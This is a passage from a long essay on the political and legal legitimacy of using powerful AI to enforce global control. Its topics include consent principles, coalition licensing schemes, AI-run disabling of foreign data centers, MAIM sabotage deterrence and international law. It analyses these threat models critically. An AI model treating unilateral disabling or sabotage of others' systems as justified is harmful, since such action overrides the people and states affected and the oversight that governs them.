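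The deploying group could reduce this problem by naming the judges before it acts, giving them the evidence directly, and choosing people who do not depend on the group. Including judges from the countries that the deployment harmed would also help. But if the group picks the judges itself, outsiders will reasonably suspect that it picked people who would agree with it.

#### When nothing is left to withhold

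Approval means little if refusing it would change nothing. Nguyen makes a similar point when he writes that a mandate is real only if the people who gave it can see how others use it and can take it back. If a company has already destroyed the world's AI chips, people who disapprove can perhaps demand compensation, but they cannot get back the years it takes to rebuild. If the company has gained a lasting military lead, they may not even be able to collect compensation.

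The company can reply that extinction is also irreversible, and far worse. This is a strong reason to stop a deadly AI project, but it doesn't explain why the company must stop it irreversibly. Suspending a training run and keeping the half-finished model would let the reviewers decide whether the laboratory may resume. When both methods would work, a developer that expects to seek approval later should choose the reversible one.

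### Authority that lapses

A middle position would let someone act in a true emergency but make the power temporary. A company could, for example, suspend the training run for thirty days and immediately give its evidence to a body that others had chosen. If the body did not approve a longer suspension, the laboratory could resume training on the thirty-first day.

A great deal depends on what happens if the body cannot agree. Russia's veto would have ended NATO's bombing if the bombing had needed the Council's approval to continue, but Russia needed a resolution to stop it, which the Western members could veto. If a power lapses unless the body renews it, the burden of persuading others falls on the deploying group, which is where Estlund would put it. But one obstinate member may then block renewal and let a dangerous project resume.

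Simmons could still say that the company has no right to command the laboratory even for a day. The company might do somewhat better under Estlund's test, because it is easier to accept a company ruling for thirty days than indefinitely. Estlund thinks permanently placing some people under others needs more justification than majority rule does, since a voter in the minority may later be in the majority. Nguyen is stricter about how power begins, and would not let an emergency excuse the lack of an initial mandate. He also wants emergency powers to expire, and wants fresh authorization whenever an AI gets new tools, new data or a new objective.

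Another compromise treats a good outcome as a reason for leniency but not as authorization. The company would admit that it had no right to act, hand over its evidence and accept a court's judgment. If it had prevented a catastrophe, the court could reduce or waive its punishment, but the laboratory could still claim compensation. The threat of punishment may deter a company from attempting a rescue, though it should not deter one that sincerely expects everyone to die otherwise.

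Like Soares' promised handover, both compromises are credible only if someone can make the company give up its power. One remedy would be to build the AI to run only with keys that outside bodies renew each week, much as Buterin proposes for AI chips. The company would have to arrange this before the emergency, while those bodies could still refuse.

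## Whether everyone affected must have a say

If outside bodies controlled access to a powerful AI, somebody would still have to decide whom those bodies should represent. They could represent everyone the AI affects, or only the people its operators command or coerce, a group that can be smaller by billions of people.

Suppose the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia form a coalition. About 600 million people live in these countries, and roughly 440 million can vote. Their governments announce that nobody in the world may train a new frontier AI without a license from the coalition, and that the coalition's AI will find and disable any data center used to break this rule. All five legislatures have approved the plan, but nobody has asked the other 7.7 billion people.

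### Everyone the decision affects

Supporters of an international body rely on the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces the principle's appeal to people's desire for a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. Under this principle, if a town plans to pump its sewage into a river, the next town downstream should also get to vote on the plan.

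The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle demands far more than this. Who is affected depends on what people decide. If the first town votes to build a treatment plant, no sewage reaches its neighbors, so nobody could know until after the vote whether the neighbors were entitled to take part. The options on the ballot also matter, because a council that asks only where to put the sewage pipe has already shut out people who would have preferred no pipe.

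*Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) therefore includes as voters all those who will probably be "affected by any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda", even a decision that nobody proposed. A parliament debating school meals could have spent the money on foreign aid, so foreigners have a claim to vote on school meals. Goodin accepts the implication that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything.

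Goodin thinks it does no harm to include people with no stake in a decision, since they would vote at random and their votes would make no difference. That is doubtful, because people also vote on principle or to help their friends. He concedes that a world democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about strangers.

Macdonald's *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* treats the principle as a rule for sharing power inside institutions, not as moral advice to the people who already hold it. On that reading, the coalition would have to give Kenyans some of the power to decide to satisfy the principle, and promising to keep their interests in mind would not be enough.

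### Nozick's suitors and Whelan's circle

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to a say in it. In one of his examples, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Nozick also imagines someone lending a group of people a bus for a year. They come to depend on it, but they get no say in whether the owner takes it back.

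These examples work because the decision already belongs to somebody. The bus example is a good argument for letting the coalition stop selling its own chips, even to buyers who have come to rely on them. But a data center in Nairobi does not belong to the coalition, so Nozick's respect for ownership counts against disabling it.

Frederick Whelan, a political theorist, pointed out a different problem in 1983, which is that someone has to decide who the affected people are before they can vote. That decision also affects people, so by the same principle they should vote on it, but someone would first have to decide who gets that vote. Each vote would require an earlier one, so voting could never start.

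Goodin's version avoids this circle by including everybody from the start. But *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his reading, though the only coherent one, cannot draw the boundaries between democratic units, which is what people wanted the principle for. His reading also fails to distinguish the license scheme from Canadian school meals, since it would entitle Kenyans to vote on both.

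Anyone applying the principle therefore has to ask how seriously a decision affects people. That brings back disputes about where to draw the line, but they matter less for the license scheme than for most decisions, because even a fairly strict version of the principle would include nearly everybody. If the coalition is right about the danger, everyone's life depends on the scheme, and if it is wrong, people everywhere may lose the benefits of better AI.

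### Everyone the decision binds

Under the all-subjected principle, only people whom a decision binds or coerces can claim a say in it. If a town plans a pipe that will carry its sewage downstream, its residents may vote on the pipe because they have to pay for it. The people downstream have no vote, even though they have to put up with the sewage, because nobody has ordered them to do anything.

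Giving a say only to people who are coerced, rather than to everyone affected, might still include a great many people. In 2008, the philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued that a state must justify its coercion democratically to everyone it coerces. States use threats and force to keep foreigners from crossing their borders without permission, so he concluded that citizens have no right to settle their border policy without foreigners. He included foreigners who never try to cross, because border laws threaten them too, just as a law against theft threatens people who never think of stealing.

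David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, replied in 2010 that border controls usually prevent people from doing something, which is different from coercing them. A robber who demands a wallet forces his victim to do one particular thing, while a border guard who turns a traveler away stops her from doing one thing and leaves her free to do many others. Miller thinks the state owes her reasons for turning her away, but not a vote. Abizadeh holds that a threat subjects one person's will to another's no matter how many other choices remain.

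If Abizadeh is right, the license scheme coerces the whole world, because the coalition's threat applies to anyone who might train an AI, even people who never will, such as a Kenyan herder. If Miller is right, most people abroad have no claim to a vote, since they can still do almost anything else with their computers. Engineers whom the coalition forces to register their chips or admit inspectors would probably have a claim under his view, but they might number only in the thousands. Miller's argument weakens if countries start to need frontier AI to run their hospitals or defend themselves, because a ban would then leave them with few good choices.

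The all-subjected principle has a serious gap because the powerful can endanger people without giving them orders. A developer whose pivotal act might kill a billion people commands none of them, so if the principle covers only commands, it gives them no claim to be heard. Extending it to coercion may still leave out people whom the developer puts at risk but does not coerce.

### Counting the voters

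The United Nations projects a world population of about 8.3 billion in 2026. The table shows how many of these people have a claim to a say in the coalition's license scheme, and how many would have one if the coalition only offered protective tools that people could refuse. The counts include children, whose parents or guardians would have to speak for them.

| Principle | License scheme | Protective tools only |
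|---|---|---|
| All-affected, as Goodin reads it | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| All-subjected, if Abizadeh is right about coercion | 8.3 billion | 600 million |
| All-subjected, if Miller is right about coercion | 600 million, plus the people abroad whom the coalition forces to do particular things | 600 million |

The 600 million keep their claim to a say in every case because they live under the coalition's laws and pay for its AI. The world has roughly 5.9 billion adults, so the coalition's 440 million voters would make up about 7.5 percent of a world electorate. If every adult voted and all 440 million supported the license scheme, it would still need about 2.5 billion votes from other countries to win a majority.

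If the coalition only sends out protective tools, people abroad have no claim to a say under the all-subjected principle, because nobody has to install the tools. They keep their claim under Goodin's all-affected principle, because the coalition could have used the same AI to restrict them. The all-subjected principle is more sensible here, since hardly anyone thinks a company must consult the whole world before publishing a free patch. But it handles the developer's gamble with a billion lives badly, and the all-affected principle handles it better. A reasonable compromise would give a say to anyone whom a deployment coerces or exposes to grave danger they cannot avoid. The coalition could then give away its tools without asking anyone abroad, unless the tools themselves created such a danger. It would need permission from far more people than its own voters for the license scheme.

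### People who gain and people not yet born

The all-affected principle gives a say to people who gain from a decision as well as to those who lose. If the license scheme prevents extinction, everyone alive gains from it, but the coalition's AI companies also gain because it removes their competitors. Those companies would get to vote on the scheme along with the people whose work it shuts down.

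People have no complaint about not being asked when they agree that they gained, as a homeowner does when the fire brigade saves her house. But a cancer patient who thinks AI would have found her a cure may not agree that the license scheme benefited her.

People who will be born later have even more at stake, and they cannot vote. About 130 million babies are born each year, so births over roughly the next 65 years will outnumber everyone now alive. Any permanent deployment would affect far more future people than current voters.

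Goodin thinks personal guardians would not work for people in the distant future. Parents can speak for their children because they know and love them. But if everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, then in 300 years each person alive today will have 1,024 tenth-generation descendants (Goodin's figure of 256 is too low) and share each of them with 1,023 other ancestors. Nobody can feel much special responsibility for so many strangers. Goodin would rather have governments write duties to future people into law, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future who complains when governments break those duties.

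Goodin also thinks today's voters have no right to bind future voters. John Stuart Mill argued that respect for people's choices is no reason to let them sell themselves into slavery, and Goodin applies the same reasoning to whole peoples. In his view, they may hand over authority only to someone who will keep responding to their wishes. If so, even a unanimous worldwide vote could not authorize the coalition to keep a permanent military lead while answering only to its own voters. The world could vote for a license scheme, provided that later voters could repeal it.

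Future people might still want the coalition to act, since they will never exist if an AI kills everyone first. But a developer could abuse that argument by claiming to speak for trillions of unborn people who outnumber everyone who objects. A commissioner whose powers come from legislation would be much easier to hold to account than a company that had appointed itself the guardian of future people.

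### Erman and Furendal on AI

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal have done much to bring these questions into the study of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) argues that people too often judge AI governance only by whether it prevents bad outcomes. It argues that AI governance also needs political legitimacy, which requires at least a "democratic minimum", and that much of today's global AI governance lacks important properties needed for legitimacy.

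They distinguish governance *of* AI, in which people make rules for the technology, from governance *by* AI, in which an AI makes decisions for people, and they think handing certain decisions to AI would damage legitimacy. The coalition's plan might involve both, since legislators would write the license rules but an AI might decide which data centers had broken them. Even a worldwide vote for the rules would not settle whether an AI should have the power to decide who had broken them.

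*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) holds that AI's development should arguably be under democratic control because AI affects everyone, but that the details, including who should have a say, depend on why people value democracy. Those who value it because it protects people's interests will probably prefer the all-affected principle, while those who value it because nobody should have to obey rules that others made will lean toward the all-subjected principle.

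Erman and Furendal warn in a handbook chapter, *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), that control by a few powerful states and companies could entrench global hierarchies. They want people affected by AI to be able to influence its regulation, and they consider strong legal frameworks essential. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they accept that companies may improve transparency and accountability, but think companies currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic. For example, Kenyans could read the criteria Anthropic published for choosing Glasswing partners, but had no vote on them.

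This work explains what is missing better than how to supply it. The description of a related research project, Stockholm University's *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence and its Democratic Challenges*, acknowledges that nobody has worked out in enough detail what collective decisions by the people AI affects would involve.

### Asking all of humanity

Some people think that building superintelligence at all requires humanity's consent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites two works for the claim that building it without that consent is an "impermissible imposition". One is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, whose central claim is a prediction that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The other is an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future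 of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Rost's bibliography incorrectly lists "ASI without humanity's consent is theft" as the essay's subtitle.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) writes that a decision to build more powerful and independent systems should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole", and only after people have learned how to do it safely. He does not propose a worldwide vote. In his example of how to start, the US government would ask companies, including foreign ones that use US-made chips, to stop any training run above 10^27 operations. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement, and export controls would keep high-end chips from countries that did not sign.

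Aguirre would therefore seek humanity's consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but not before a few governments stop people from building it. A good argument for this difference is that a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to leave the patient alone, and that waiting keeps the choice open. He admits that waiting has "a real cost", because cures for diseases would take longer. The surgeon comparison also fails to cover enforcement, because a surgeon's right to refuse an operation she thinks too risky does not entitle her to stop other surgeons from operating.

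The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy ...". It does not define the public or specify how much support would be enough. The condition might require a majority of Americans or a majority in every country, and the choice could decide whether the ban ever ended.

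The signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute's pages give totals from about 71,000 to 134,000 signatures. The variety of signers is good evidence that the idea appeals to very different people, but the list is not a mandate from humanity, since even the higher total is about one person in 62,000.

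### What people say they want

The institute also released a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the present course of unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes beyond the figures, because some of the other 95 percent may have been undecided or wanted only modest rules. Aguirre said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable and that the institute had, but the poll covered only Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity.

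In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55 percent of people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively and 53 percent trusted the European Union, but only 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. A coalition led by the United States would therefore start with the trust of only a minority in many countries. So would the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which the United States and China would run at first.

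In another 2025 survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, about 70 percent of people across 47 countries thought AI needed regulation, and roughly three-quarters expected international laws. These results are encouraging for supporters of an international body, but people can trust a government to regulate AI, or want international laws, without agreeing to let anyone disable data centers abroad. Respondents also often answer such questions without having thought much about them.

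### Substitutes for consent

#### A citizens' assembly

An assembly gives people time to think. In 2021, organizers chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change over several weeks, with help from experts. An AI assembly of the same size, with seats allocated by population, would have about 18 members from India and seven from the coalition's five countries. Kenya might have one member or none.

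A hundred people are too few to measure world opinion precisely. Even if they were chosen perfectly at random, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 would not show which side most people would take after similar discussions. A thousand members would reduce the margin to about 3 points. The organizers would also choose the experts and the questions, which would give them considerable influence. An assembly could expose objections that the coalition had missed, but being chosen by lottery would not give its members authority over everyone else.

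#### Hypothetical consent

The coalition might instead argue that everyone would agree to its scheme if they understood the facts. Doctors reason this way when they treat an unconscious patient. They cannot ask her, nearly everyone in her position would want treatment, and she can refuse further care when she wakes up. But most people abroad are able to answer, and the coalition could ask at least some of them.

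The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, nobody can force him to sell it at that price on Wednesday, after he has learned that it is valuable. What people would agree to can help show whether a scheme is fair, as in Estlund's test of acceptability to all qualified points of view, but it does not show that they have agreed. The coalition would also be assuming that informed people would share its view of the danger, which many informed people dispute.

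#### Weighted votes

Some philosophers, including Angell and Huseby (2020) in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend weighting votes by how much the decision affects each voter. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* suggests that this weighting fits democracy best if the purpose of voting is to add up people's interests.

Weighted votes could protect a small group that stands to lose a lot, but they might not do so here. Suppose one million people abroad would lose their livelihoods under the license scheme, and each gets 100 votes. Together they would have 100 million votes against 5.9 billion, or less than 2 percent of the total. People would also disagree about the weights. If new AI is likely to kill everyone, all voters have roughly the same enormous stake in stopping it. If it is harmless and would cure cancer, cancer patients have far more at stake than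 most people. Whoever set the weights would first have to decide how dangerous AI is, which is another form of Whelan's circle.

#### Compensation

Nozick himself accepted that people may sometimes forbid a risky activity without the consent of those who want to do it, as long as they compensate those people for the disadvantage. A society that bars someone with epilepsy from driving, for example, may have to help pay for that person's taxis. The coalition could similarly pay the laboratories it closes and give their countries access to AI that it considers safe.

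Compensating the laboratories would make the scheme fairer and give the coalition a reason not to close them carelessly. But if the coalition sets the price and the laboratories cannot refuse it, compensation is only a forced purchase. Governments also force purchases, as when they take land for a road, but the landowner can usually ask a court to set the price and lives under the laws that created the court. A laboratory in Nairobi would need a tribunal that the coalition did not control, and Kenyans would need a say in setting it up.

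## The objections of states outside the coalition

Kenya's government could challenge the license scheme on grounds not available to individual Kenyans, because international law protects states from one another. That law forbids some stabilizing deployments outright, but it barely restricts export controls, the tool the entente strategy depends on most.

### What the law forbids

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The exceptions are self-defense against an armed attack and action that the Security Council authorizes. Bombing a foreign data center is a use of force. Many governments would also count a cyberattack that did similar physical damage, though they have not agreed on how much damage is enough.

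Article 2(7) of the UN Charter bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs, except when the Security Council is enforcing peace. The customary principle of non-intervention gives states similar protection from one another. The International Court of Justice explained the principle in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), after the United States had armed and trained rebels fighting Nicaragua's government and had mined the country's harbors. The Court held that every state may freely choose its political and economic system and its foreign policy, and that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion to affect those choices.

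The Court refused to recognize a right to intervene against a state because of its ideology or political system. This raises a legal difficulty for Amodei's hope that democratic intelligence services will weaken autocracies from within. The Court also said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted the limit, so a lasting military lead is not unlawful in itself.

Governments disagree about whether entering foreign computers is unlawful when it involves neither force nor coercion. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that sovereignty creates any separate rule for cyberspace. In 2024 the African Union declared that any unauthorized access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful. Under the African Union's position, foreign police who broke into a laptop in Nairobi to delete malware would violate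 Kenya's sovereignty, though they would break no international rule under Britain's.

| Deployment by a state | Ban on force | Non-intervention | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing protective tools | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Repairing foreign computers uninvited | Only if it does serious damage | Probably no breach | Disputed |
| Restricting chip exports | No breach | Usually no breach | No breach |
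| Secretly corrupting AI training abroad | Disputed if nothing physical breaks | Probably a breach, if a state can be coerced without knowing it | Disputed |
| Bombing a data center | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Holding a lasting military lead | Only if the holder threatens unlawful force | Only if the holder uses it to coerce | No breach |

These rules bind states, so a company's sabotage of a foreign laboratory would breach the Charter only if a state was responsible for it. The company would probably still commit crimes under the laboratory's national law, and its home government might have broken a separate duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states.

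Little of this applies to export controls. The United States had also cut off aid to Nicaragua, reduced sugar imports from the country by 90 percent and then banned trade with it. The Court did not think these measures violated the principle of non-intervention, though it found that the embargo broke a commercial treaty between the two countries. China challenged American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in 2022, but trade law has an exception for essential security interests, and the United States denies that the organization may review how it uses that exception.

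Developing countries have long wanted stricter rules against economic pressure. A 1970 UN General Assembly declaration says that no state may use such pressure to make another give up its sovereign rights. By that standard, a chip embargo meant to change how a country governs itself would be easier to challenge than one meant only to keep chips from its army.

Even a clear breach may have few consequences. The United States stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case before the judgment and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

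### What China says

China's public objection is more political than legal. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI from "hostile actors." The declaration did not name China, but on the same day the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings."

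The signers include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies, so Amodei's argument that elected governments act for their voters cannot justify the whole group. It is also harder to tell China's leaders that they are outside the group because nobody elected them.

Chinese officials and state media had responded similarly to Amodei's September essay. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. An editorial in the state-run Global Times more bluntly accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's AI development first and negotiate a slowdown afterward, according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026). NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown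 Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the editorial also claimed excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" over AI.

The accusation is unfair to Amodei's motives but reasonably accurate about his policy, since he wants to keep the chip controls while talking to China about safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on those terms would look like. The editorial's claim about loss of control is also plausible, because laboratories that don't share what they learn from accidents are more likely to repeat them.

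China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, quotes its commitment to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit." Reports of its founding mention no power to stop a dangerous project, so it is closer to a forum than to the authority Baruch wanted.

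The next day, President Xi Jinping warned countries against using national security as a pretext for overreach or pursuing one nation's security at the expense of others, as Jadama (2026) reports in *Chinese President Unveils 4-point Vision For AI Development, Global Governance*. His complaint is essentially about the security dilemma. It is reasonable, though China's neighbors could make the same complaint about China's military.

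China also has its own reasons for courting excluded states. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di recommends subsidies, financial support and "diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A government that gave in to that pressure would be consenting no more freely than one that joined Amodei's coalition for fear of losing chips.

### What other outsiders say

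Most developing countries worry more about having no access to AI than about losing a race for it. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI also means making it available to everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skilled workers, data and money are scarcest. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) also focuses on development and on building Africans' own capacity.

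China is responding to that demand. It has promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). The incentives in the entente strategy would compete with such offers, and many governments might gladly accept both.

But access to AI does not give a country a say in the rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as telling the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table." Kenya, for example, could receive excellent AI from either side and still have no vote on whether somebody may disable a data center in Nairobi.

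### The precedent of nuclear inequality

Excluded states have heard before that only certain countries can safely hold a dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes a country as a nuclear power only if it had tested a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. That rule includes China, which tested one in 1964, but excludes India, which tested one in 1974.

The other members gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. More than half a century later, all five still have their weapons. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which took away one of the non-nuclear states' best means of pressing for disarmament. Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, attacked the arrangement in his 1998 essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

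Supporters can answer that an unequal rule is sometimes worth accepting, since a fairer Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might have left far more countries with nuclear weapons. Most non-nuclear states have stayed in the treaty, presumably because they would rather live with five privileged countries than with thirty nuclear-armed neighbors.

An AI coalition that imposed its license scheme on every country would be harder to defend than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's non-nuclear members signed it and may withdraw, but a country outside the coalition would not have agreed to the scheme. The restrictions would also deprive countries of more. A country can produce electricity and treat cancer without a nuclear bomb, but the chips and models that a coalition might withhold are useful in hospitals as well as armies.

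To make the bargain fairer, the coalition could promise other countries specific benefits by fixed dates and let the restrictions expire if it broke those promises. The nuclear powers, by contrast, accepted no deadline for disarmament.

### Whether sovereignty protects dangerous AI

The coalition's best reply is that sovereignty cannot include a right to endanger everyone. If a government lets a company build an AI that may kill people in every country, it can hardly call the project a domestic affair.

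International law partly supports this. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in the Canadian town of Trail damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal required Canada to pay compensation and set controls on the smelter's operation.

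But the two governments had agreed to the tribunal, and the United States did not send agents to disable the smelter. The tribunal also required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, and crop damage is much easier to prove than a forecast about an unfinished AI. The case is a good precedent for holding a government responsible for dangerous AI, but not for letting its rivals decide alone that the AI is dangerous and destroy it.

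The argument that a state forfeits the protection of sovereignty by endangering everyone also applies to the coalition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company, and the most capable models are mostly American. China could use the argument to demand inspections of laboratories in California, just as the coalition would use it to inspect laboratories in Shanghai.

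Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Even a 10 percent risk would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, and the leading countries would be imposing it on people outside the coalition, who would not share in the victory.

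Outsiders cannot rely on any assurance from the coalition that its laboratories are more careful, or that its lead gives it time to make AI safe, unless it says when it will slow down. Zilan Qian, a researcher of Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. She writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that the policies she examined implied "the larger, the better." A coalition that always needs a larger lead can postpone its own safety measures indefinitely while enforcing them on others.

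Sovereignty shouldn't protect a reckless project in any country. The coalition could fairly insist on this if it accepted the same limits and inspectors it wanted for everyone else.

### Answering a bid for dominance with sabotage

An excluded state can resist peacefully by securing its own networks, building its own AI or refusing to sell the coalition what it needs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says that China's hold over critical raw materials could disrupt the AI plans of the United States and its partners. Withholding these materials is as lawful as withholding chips, with the same exceptions. Weaker countries could ask the General Assembly to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, as it did on nuclear weapons in 1994. The opinion would not be binding, but it would show how the Court interprets the law.

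If the coalition broke the law first, the victim could also take countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts that the law permits in order to make the other side stop. They must be proportionate and must not involve force.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect powerful states to go further and threaten to sabotage any rival that bids for dominance through AI, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They reason that if the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals may be at its mercy. Large data centers are hard to hide and harder to protect, so a rival can probably disrupt the project before it succeeds. They expect the leading state to recognize this and give up its bid.

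*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the AI superpowers are already roughly in this standoff, and that it could hold without long treaty negotiations. The paper therefore opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which assumes that China would wait quietly for the result. To keep the standoff stable, states would make clear what would provoke them, place large data centers far from cities and open suspicious projects to inspection. The standoff is meant to buy time rather than last for decades.

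Critics doubt that states could see enough of one another's AI progress for MAIM's threat of sabotage to work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that this progress will be harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues give grounds for the same doubt when they argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because nobody could verify it and each side would fear the other's secret work. If secret work is that hard to rule out, spies may also miss a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that the threat of sabotage would push states to allow inspections, but a state that wanted to win might hide its project instead.

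Mistaken attacks are a danger too. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack everybody can see, whereas under MAIM they threaten to act against an AI that has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose each of two rivals has a 1 percent chance each month of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and sabotaging it. Over five years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 70 percent, and the victim might retaliate with more than sabotage.

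#### Whether the resistance would be legitimate

A state that threatens sabotage to keep its independence has a better moral claim than one that uses sabotage to gain supremacy, because it is trying to preserve its ability to refuse what others want to impose on it. But it would still be imposing its judgment on people in the leading state who never agreed to it. The threat would also be hard to justify under international law, because training an AI is not an armed attack and the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as its use.

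An excluded state's claim that it may threaten to sabotage a project is strongest if the threat is public, applies only to a project that could leave other states defenseless, and ends when the project accepts fair inspection. The state making the threat should accept the same inspection at home. If China sabotaged an American project and then raced ahead with its own, it would have replaced one bid for dominance with another. If an excluded state may stop a project on these grounds, the coalition may too, so the argument gives neither side a special right to act.

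MAIM would also do little for most excluded states. China might deter the United States, but Kenya could not deter either country. Hendrycks and colleagues group "small pariah states" with terrorists as rogue actors who should not get advanced chips, and the superpowers would presumably decide which states counted as pariahs.

### States that both sides want

Some middle-sized countries can bargain instead. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them technological swing states, meaning countries with useful technology and enough freedom to deal with both the United States and China. South Korea, Singapore and India are the main examples.

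Tran describes three strategies for swing states. They can delay commitments to keep access to both sides' technology, side with one power on some matters and not on others, or act as brokers between the two powers' rules, for example by certifying AI systems. Brokering is possible because outsiders cannot easily see how advanced AI works. If neither the United States nor China believes the other's assurances, a country whose auditors both trust can verify them. Singapore, for instance, might host inspectors who check American and Chinese laboratories against the same standard, which would help with the verification that Amodei and Ryan both want.

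All three of Tran's examples signed the American-led declaration in November 2026. They may have been aligning selectively, since a promise to protect supply chains does not have to stop them from buying Chinese models or talking to Beijing about safety. But the declaration also calls on signers to help enforce one another's rules on sensitive technology. The more they help enforce American controls, the less China will trust them as brokers.

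Delay is also risky, because a supplier can withdraw access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign users found in June 2026, and other countries may write the rules in the meantime. India's nuclear history is more encouraging for countries that hold out. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in 2008 the United States persuaded the main nuclear suppliers to exempt it from their ban on trade with countries outside the treaty's safeguards. The United States wanted India as a partner, and a smaller country that refused to sign could not have expected the same treatment.

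## Emergency powers and the plea of necessity

A state that secretly ruined a foreign laboratory's chips would probably break international law. It might still argue that it had no other way to prevent a catastrophe, a defense called the plea of necessity. The plea excuses an act that has already happened, whereas the emergency powers in many constitutions authorize officials in advance to do things they normally may not. A government planning a stabilizing deployment could try to rely on either.

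### Article 25

In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other measures failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger and said that everything else had failed. No country protested.

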